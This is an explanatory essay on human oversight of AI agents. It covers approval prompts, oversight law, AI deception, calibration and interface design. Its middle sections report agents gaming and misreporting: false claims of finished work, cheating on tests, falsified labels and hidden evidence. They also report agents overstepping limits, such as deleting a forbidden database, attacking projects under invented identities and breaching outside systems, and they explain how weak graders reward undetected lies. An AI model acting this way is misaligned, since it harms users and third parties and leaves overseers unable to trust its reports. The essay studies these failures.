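The students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues regretted that the agent had sent an email without asking, but they didn't want to be asked about everything. They wanted to be asked for approval least, at 2.40 out of 5, when the task was identifying the final version of an assignment, which the researchers had given the highest stakes. The agent only named the file, and the student could check it before handing anything in.

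Pochampally and colleagues infer that people want control over actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't produce this demand. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which may explain some of the difference. They were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sent mail without showing it first.

Agents would ask for approval far less often if they did so only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the estimate is rough.

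People can also do much better than Anthropic's testers when they understand what they are approving. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants in the group that had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

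One of the seven excessive actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that fairly harmless call, they blocked about 68% of the excessive actions. The descriptions were in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants also knew the agent's tasks, saw only 18 requests, and met excessive actions often enough to stay alert. Any of these differences could explain the gap between Yan's result and 13.6%, and the two experiments can't separate their effects.

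Even under these favourable conditions, 12 of the 34 participants allowed the agent to delete an old work timesheet permanently, and 12 let it read private messages. Participants also couldn't have relied on their sense of control to notice such lapses. Another group, which set standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions but didn't report reliably less control than those who approved each action.

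### Does requiring a human overseer make things worse?

Like approval prompts, many laws let a machine propose an action as long as a person decides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that such rules can do harm. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

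Green begins with evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms and that explanations and training do not reliably improve their performance. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

He then argues that an overseer who can't do the job still makes the system look safe. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and that person may also take the blame when the algorithm fails.

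Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that those changes expose defendants to the errors that worried the court.

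The same thing could happen at the engineering firm. Suppose its managers know the agent sometimes promises impossible delivery dates, but they let it write to clients because an employee approves each message. If she approves sixty messages a day without reading them, the impossible dates will still reach clients. The managers will also have less reason to fix the agent or take it off client email, because they believe she is checking them.

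Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the overseer can't know the right answer at the time. But an agent's user often knows whether she asked for something, and Yan's participants used that knowledge to block most of what the agent had no authority to do. Green's pessimism is more convincing where the overseer has to judge the quality of work she could not have done herself.

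*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues more generally that oversight can work, but that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. An approval prompt gives the user the power, but not the knowledge if the command it shows is unreadable, and answering fifty earlier prompts may have worn down the user's self-control.

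Green accepts that better design could help somewhat, for example by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He doubts that design or training can remove the problem, but he does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms alone. Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews the case before the agency may adopt the system.

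Anthropic's study is the kind of evidence he asks for because it directly tests whether the human check works. But the company ran the study on its own product, when people were already relying on the prompts, and decided for itself what should replace them.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company would benefit from such rules, but the evidence largely supports its position on mandatory approval. However, Green's argument applies equally to monitoring. A law that accepted monitoring without proof that observers notice problems in time would have the same flaw as one that required approval.

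### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not prescribe approval of each action. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to carry it out.

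These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. An agent that books travel or writes ordinary code will usually fall outside them, but Article 14 would apply if the engineering firm had an agent sift job applications. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

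*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of it, which is a weaker duty than reducing it. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

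Article 14 probably doesn't require an approval prompt before every action, since an overseer can override or stop a system without authorising each step. Such prompts may not be sufficient either, because a prompt that shows only the command lets the overseer refuse an action but does little to help her understand it.

Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) quotes the article, which requires that people be "enabled" to oversee the system "as appropriate and proportionate". A deployer wanting a firmer standard could plant harmless test cases among the decisions its overseers review and count how many they stop. If they stopped only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the deployer would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

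## How do agents mislead the people who work with them?

People who oversee an agent learn about much of its work from the agent's own reports. An employee who reads "client confirmed" in a summary probably won't check the email thread. If the summary is false, she may miss the mistake even if she is alert and has full power to stop the agent.

### Does deception require intent?

Researchers disagree about whether a false summary counts as deception when nobody can show that the agent meant to mislead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites philosophers such as Linsky, Horne and Faulkner, who hold that deception must be intentional, which excludes honest mistakes. Accounts that apply this view to AI usually add a condition about belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses the term only when a language model deliberately tries to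 create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a deceiver must privately hold accurate beliefs about the facts while misleading someone else, and researchers who can't show this by experiment should be cautious about using the word "deception".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) drop both conditions in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. They do so because nobody has settled whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, while the false beliefs these systems cause are easy to observe and do harm either way. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intent, an approach it takes from research on animal behaviour, which faces a similar problem.

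Deception is harder to identify in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher who catches a model saying something false may therefore be seeing it play a role. Park and colleagues argue that this changes little, because a model can learn to adopt deceptive roles, and its messages still mislead the person who reads them.

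A middle position defines intent by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the employee were certain to believe that the client had confirmed, whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would then have had no reason to prefer "client confirmed" to an accurate summary, it wrote those words to produce the belief, and the deception was intentional. If it would still have preferred those words, perhaps because summaries in its training data usually end that way, the false belief was a side effect.

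The definition without intent is broad enough that Park and colleagues include models that repeat common misconceptions from their training data, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model can favour such a statement because it is common in text rather than for its misleading effect. He accepts that the broad definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining them.

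The broad definition is enough for a user who only wants to know whether she can rely on a summary. The cause of a false summary matters when she has to predict where the next one will appear. A model that repeats myths will repeat them to everyone, including people who can easily check. If a model makes false reports when they bring an advantage, they will be most frequent where checking is weakest, so a good record on closely watched tasks would be weak evidence about its reports on other tasks.

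### Error, unsupported claim and strategic falsehood

An agent may falsely report "client confirmed" for several reasons. It may have misread a reply, never looked for one, or read a refusal and reported success because that completed the task. The employee sees the same report in each case, but the causes leave different evidence.

| Cause of the false report | What the agent's log shows | If the falsehood stops bringing an advantage |
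|---|---|---|
| Error | It opened a reply and misread it | Errors continue at about the same rate |
| Unsupported claim | It never looked for a reply | Claims may continue out of habit |
| Strategic falsehood | It read a refusal | False reports become rarer |

An agent's log is the easiest evidence to obtain, and researchers can quickly use it to find claims that no recorded action supports. It is less useful for telling whether an agent misread a client's reply or misreported it strategically, since the log shows the agent opening the reply in both cases. To distinguish the two, researchers need many runs in which they vary what the agent stands to gain.

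Shkolnikov explains why a single case can't show whether a system is deceptive. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and hide the trade, which looks like deceit even though the two tosses are independent.

One test compares how often a system denies a trade it made, which protects the profit, with how often it admits to a trade it never made, which gains nothing. A merely inaccurate system should make both mistakes, so a surplus of false denials suggests that the advantage plays a part. However, a model with a general habit of answering "no" would produce the same surplus. A stronger test keeps the question the same and changes what the recipient knows. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that the recipient's knowledge could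 change how strongly a model favoured the deceptive answer. He also found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it seemed to reveal.

Shkolnikov applies stricter standards to a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid the tip from its fictional boss. He objects that the researchers supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so the experiment doesn't show that the model came up with a deceptive aim on its own. This objection is more relevant to who is to blame than to whether the boss was deceived. A salesman who lies to meet a target is lying even if his employer set the target, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

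### False reports about the agent's own work

Coding agents have many opportunities to make false reports, because users ask them for results that are hard to inspect, such as a program that passes its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One test counted misleading statements in the models' final responses to coding tasks, including false claims that they had completed an action, verified their work or left a process running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. A second test used tasks that normally required a search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

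OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratio between the models is more informative than either rate. To estimate behaviour in ordinary work, the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model generate a new final turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. An AI monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour by severity. The serious category covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Most of what the monitor found was minor, a category that includes overstating confidence and overclaiming success.

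Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, also examined Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Apollo counted the runs in which the model falsified data labels.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Past coding tasks with a minor flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Past coding tasks with a serious flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Runs with falsified data labels (Apollo) | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

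The flags cover all misaligned behaviour, not only deception, though OpenAI reports that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became less common. The monitor relied largely on the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags may reflect less revealing reasoning. The coding test is less affected by this problem because it looked at what the model told the user at the end.

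In the Apollo test, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims when a person asked follow-up questions, or withheld a correction. It produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. At the original rate it would have produced about 34, so a sentence or two about consequences seems to have made a difference.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card for the model, as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*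 (Buntz, 2026).

Cheating misleads anyone who looks only at the score, though it isn't deception if the agent discloses the shortcut. METR estimated the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR also reported that Sol had shown a tendency to conceal misbehaviour. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence.

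### How training can reward a false report

An agent can learn to make false reports without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't fully check the work, it partly rewards attempts for looking successful.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. A false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and loses *k* points if the grader detects it, which happens with probability *q*. An honest report of failure earns *h* points. The false claim earns (1 − *q*) − *qk* points on average, so honesty scores higher only if *q* is greater than (1 − *h*)/(1 + *k*). If the grader detects 70% of false claims but gives 0 points for both detected lies and admitted failures, false claims earn 0.3 points on average and training will favour them. With a 1-point penalty for detected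 lies, they average −0.4 points and honest reports score higher. Partial credit for admitting failure also lowers the detection rate needed for honesty to score higher.

A grader can penalize only the false claims it detects, so training may teach the model to make fewer false claims or to make ones that are harder to detect. The scores can look equally good in both cases. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to notice, and would be more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

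In an especially simple case described by Park and colleagues, researchers running a digital evolution experiment used a safety test to eliminate program variants that replicated too fast, and the programs evolved to play dead during the test. They could evolve this behaviour without representing the tester in any way, because selection favoured any variant that passed.

The evidence from coding agents fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI says most misaligned behaviour in coding happens because agents are too eager to finish the task and interpret the user's instructions too permissively, and it says its training penalises cheating. But none of its comparisons changed only the reward, so they can't show how much of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from better grading.

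### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a running service depends on, and then misstated what could be recovered. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent had instructions forbidding the deletion. The paper cites the case as a failure of reliability, along with an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent.

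The deletion and the misstatement are separate failures. The agent had no authority to delete the data, and an approval prompt or a restriction on database access might have stopped it. The misstatement was in a report, and reports usually reach the user without any such check. The user relies on the report to decide how to repair the damage. If an agent tells her that data is gone when a backup exists, she may spend days rebuilding it by hand, or overwrite the backup in the process.

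The agent's false statement that the user's data was beyond recovery doesn't by itself show that the agent lied. It may have known nothing about the recovery system and produced a plausible answer, or checked the system and misunderstood what it found. A strategic falsehood would require some sign that the agent had accurate information and that the false version served an objective. It's hard to see how telling the user that her data was lost would help an agent appear successful, so an unsupported claim seems at least as likely. In all these cases, the user needs to check the backups herself instead of asking the agent that caused the damage.

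### Agreement and warmth

An agent can also mislead through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This can happen even when every entry in the agent's log is accurate. If the employee writes "this fare is refundable, right?" and the agent agrees because she seems to expect it, the log will contain only the question and the answer, not the reason the agent agreed.

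Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception because it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of the user's approval rather than the truth. They cite research in which chatbots mirrored the user's position on ethically complex questions. One of these studies, by Perez and colleagues, also found that models gave less accurate answers when the user appeared less educated. Park and colleagues predict that sycophantic systems could entrench users' false beliefs and gradually lead them to delegate more. The research tested models from 2023 or earlier, so it shows that sycophancy can arise but provides little evidence of how common it is in current agents.

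Warmth is a matter of tone and does not require agreement. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue the conversation. Everyone could search the web or use other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

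When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, though the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above one to almost four. Warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy on these questions. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

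The estimated effect of a warm tone was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, although it just missed statistical significance for right answers (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong ones). Yazan and colleagues present their finding as evidence that warmth leads to over-reliance, but the simplest reading is that a warm tone made people somewhat more likely to agree whatever the chatbot said. That would help users of a system that is usually right and harm them when it errs, but it wouldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

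Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers. Participants seemed to have decided beforehand whether to check, as 82 of the 199 opened at least one page unrelated to AI for every question, and 63 never did. Those who reported more trust in chatbots opened such pages less, though the researchers asked about trust only after the task, which could have affected the answers. Opening more of these pages did not predict higher accuracy, but Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so this doesn't show that checking is generally useless.

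### Human-like cues and confident phrasing

Designers can also make an agent seem more like a person. In the doctoral thesis *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) had 44 people identify places from Google Earth images with advice from an AI and from a teammate they believed was human. The AI was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. It either gave plain technical answers or introduced itself as "Pixie" and wrote warmly. After each image, participants rated whose advice had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), and then saw the correct answer.

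The plain AI had an average influence of 76.8 when it was reliable and 61.5 when it was not. Pixie's averages were 68.8 and 65.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only 11 people, so the result needs to be replicated.

Bailey's experiment suggests that people responded less to an AI's reliability when it seemed human. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poorer resolution, which can lead people to under-rely on a good system as well as over-rely on a bad one. Bailey draws the broader conclusion that human-like cues risk creating too much trust in unreliable systems, but the data support only the narrower claim. The unreliable Pixie had only slightly more influence than the unreliable plain AI (65.2 against 61.5), a difference that was far from significant.

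When an agent phrases everything confidently, users can't tell what it has checked from what it has guessed. "Client confirmed" sounds equally certain whether the agent read a reply or never looked for one. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people found chatbots more reliable than web search because the answers "sounded reasonable", and were highly confident even when their accuracy was low.

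An agent's stated confidence shows users which results to check only if it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues call this property discrimination, and even well-calibrated confidence can lack it. They tested 15 models and concluded that the areas most in need of work are predicting an agent's own failures and consistency from one run to the next.

### Misleading third parties

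Third parties are easier to mislead than users because they can't see the agent's log or settings and may not know that they are dealing with an agent. The client in Lyon has only the email. If he reads in it that the engineers have approved a delivery date, he can't tell that the agent never asked them.

Meta's CICERO, an AI built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy*, misled its human opponents. According to Park and colleagues, it promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *Diplomacy* players expect broken alliances, but with the phone call excuse CICERO exploited a belief outside the game, that the opponent was a person. Meta had used a "truthful" subset of its data in training and tried to make CICERO's messages match its planned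 moves, but these measures evidently didn't prevent the deception.

More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI reports that the institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and making legitimate contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. Other models simulated the whole environment, so Astra attacked no real projects.

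Such attacks threaten open-source software because its maintainers accept work from strangers and judge them partly by their past contributions. Requiring AI contributors to disclose that they are AIs would keep maintainers from mistaking them for humans, but it wouldn't reveal the purpose of their code.

The institute saw this kind of malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These figures cover all such attacks, not only those with invented identities. A clear instruction prevented most of the attacks, but people who delegate work often leave such limits unstated. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

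### Do tests exaggerate the problem?

Critics can fairly object that these results come from situations built to produce bad behaviour. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. METR believes the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. In the UK institute's tests, Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be unreal, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real projects.

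Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they would elsewhere. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half its samples at maximum reasoning effort, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Tests can therefore understate misconduct as well as overstate it, and the critics' objection covers only overstatement.

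This behaviour also occurs outside simulations. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that they coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents, about one in 47,000 runs, in which its models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. The institute adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task.

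Most of these agents were working on cybersecurity exercises, not everyday tasks like booking travel. Their actions show that agents can mislead people outside a simulation, but not how often users will encounter the problem. The Replit case is closer to ordinary use, but it is only one example.

OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks gives a better idea of frequency, although the company warns that it does not directly measure safety for outside users. A user who gives an agent 20 tasks each working day gives it about 5,000 a year, which at Astra's rates would produce roughly 3 serious flags and 680 minor ones. OpenAI's four serious examples all involve access or permissions that the user had not granted. If office work resembles these coding tasks, the user is most likely to meet false reporting as a small exaggeration in a routine summary, and nothing about it will prompt her to check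 the log.

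## Which designs help people trust an agent only as far as it deserves?

To encourage users to check an agent's work, designers have had the AI explain its answers, state how sure it is, withhold its answer until the user has thought about the problem, or show its plan before it starts. Any of these may simply make users more suspicious, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance, and several of the best-known experiments measured only one of the two.

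### Explanations

An explanation gives the user something to test. If the agent says it recommends a fare because it is refundable, the user can look up the fare rules and reject the recommendation if it isn't. This works only if users check the reason, and if wrong answers come with reasons they can recognize as bad.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed four substitutes, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient. The figures for the substitutes could look just as convincing, so participants had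 to look at the photo again to notice the error.

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestions with explanations followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working without AI on the same meals. Across all meals, the explained suggestions still raised the share of right ingredients from 42% to 56%. No participants saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanations rather than the advice itself.

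Other research suggests that explanations can increase or decrease people's reliance on AI advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations persuaded users that wrong advice was reliable, and another in which incoherent explanations led users to dismiss correct advice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025), a study of people working with an AI agent, cites cases where explanations reduced over-reliance or under-reliance but notes little consistency between settings.

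A likely reason for the mixed results is that many people don't examine the explanation and take its presence as a sign of competence. They then become more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues note that explanations look more useful in studies that ask people to predict the AI's output from them. People have to read the explanation to do that task, but they can skip it when making a decision.

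### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing techniques interrupt a quick decision so that people think it through. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions in the meal experiment. Participants had to either click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. All three versions included the same explanations as before.

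Over-reliance in picking the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, and the share of right ingredients on those meals rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. None of the three versions was clearly better than the others. For the complete decision, which included the best substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Forcing hardly changed accuracy over all meals (57%, against 56% with explanations alone). The researchers did not report under-reliance, but these averages allow a rough estimate. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people must have found the right ingredient in about 72% of the remaining meals with explanations alone and about 67% with forcing. This gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing also made people more suspicious of the AI's right answers, which cancelled most of the benefit.

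Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), though no more difficult to use. On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, liked the forcing designs significantly less, yet they gained the most from them. On the meals where the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while for everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

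Later experiments had every participant answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and Lee, 2024) used city photos, and Fregosi and colleagues used logic puzzles. In both, participants still switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones, especially when the AI sounded sure. Answering first therefore doesn't eliminate this error, but neither experiment shows how much it helps, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

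Forcing also suits advice better than delegation. An employee who has to choose a flight before seeing the agent's choice has already done most of the work she wanted to hand over. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it would improve the decision most. To pick those cases, a system would need a good estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Stated confidence

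A confidence display is meant to give the user that estimate. A stated confidence of 80% is calibrated if 80% of the answers given with that confidence are right. Suppose the agent marks each of 100 bookings as 80% certain and gets 80 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if the employee has time to check only 50 bookings, she can't use the scores to choose which ones, because they are all the same. If she chooses at random, she will find about 10 of the 20 errors.

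Now suppose the agent marks 50 bookings as 90% certain and gets 45 of them right, and marks the other 50 as 70% certain and gets 35 right. It is still calibrated and still gets 80 right, but she will find 15 of the 20 errors by checking the less certain half.

When an agent gives wrong confidence figures, users check the wrong things. If checking a booking takes a user three minutes and a missed error wastes 30 minutes, a booking is worth checking whenever the chance of error is above 10%. An agent that claims 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will persuade her to skip checks. She will expect to lose an average of a minute and a half per unchecked booking, but will lose six minutes.

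Li and colleagues tested miscalibrated confidence with 252 people asked to say whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Among the half of participants who received no help in judging these figures, nearly two-thirds of those with the overconfident AI thought its confidence was about right.

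Without help, participants accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI than from the calibrated one, and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident AI than from the calibrated one. Advice from the calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. The paper's rates for these two errors are hard to reconcile with its figure for how often people switched to the AI's answer, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the rates.

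The other half learned in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and saw the right answers to ten practice photos. Most now recognised the miscalibration. An ideal user would have subtracted ten points from each of the overconfident AI's figures, but participants trusted its predictions less in general and rejected correct advice more often than people with a calibrated AI. Their accuracy rose by only 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people with the calibrated AI, so the warning had mostly replaced over-reliance with distrust.

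Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 puzzles with advice that was right half the time and labelled high, medium or low confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The researchers also calculated odds ratios comparing harmful responses with helpful ones, so lower ratios are better. The ratio for giving in to wrong advice was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with reversed ones. The ratio for refusing right advice was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with reversed ones.

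The matching labels therefore reduced both errors, but the test favored them. On those puzzles, anyone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected all the low-confidence advice would never have followed a wrong answer. Real calibration is measured across many answers, and even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when it is 90% sure. The matching and reversed labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the effect.

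### Consistency in place of the agent's word

A deployer can also estimate an agent's reliability without asking the agent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and recorded how often the agent succeeded. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. The deployer therefore has to read it alongside accuracy.

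The full profile also tests agents with instructions reworded in five ways, data in different formats, and tools that fail with a probability of 20%. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. On 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, agents often failed tasks that they could sometimes solve. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

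From such a profile, the engineering firm could see if the agent books the same trip whether an employee writes "get me to Lyon by Tuesday" or "I need to be in Lyon on Tuesday morning". Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements where nobody reviews its output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

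Consistency is a limited substitute for stated confidence. An agent that misreads a refund rule may misread it the same way five times. Five runs is also a small sample, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed on all five about a third of the time. For tasks such as sending email, the repeated runs have to be done in a test environment. The researchers tested only agents, so their work doesn't show whether seeing a profile would change how much users over-rely or under-rely on an agent.

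### Reviewing the plan and the steps

Some agents write a plan first so that the user can correct mistakes before the agent acts on them. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit-card bill, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Half the participants could edit the plan. Whether or not they could edit it, half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan.

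Three of the plans were flawed and three were correct. Participants who could see but not edit the plans said they trusted the flawed ones as often as the correct ones, an average of 87% of the time across tasks for each kind. Letting participants edit the plans did not improve trust calibration on any task and worsened it on one.

The flaws were easy to miss because the plans covered the right things in a sensible order. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it would skip one transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan seemed fine to anyone who forgot it. Nobody got the right result without editing, and only 10% to 13% did with editing.

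Editing also damaged good plans. On a five-point quality scale, correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. This is a form of under-reliance that simple advice doesn't produce, because the user replaces part of a right answer with something worse. When setting an alarm, participants who could edit the plan succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases, compared with 89% to 95% for participants who could not.

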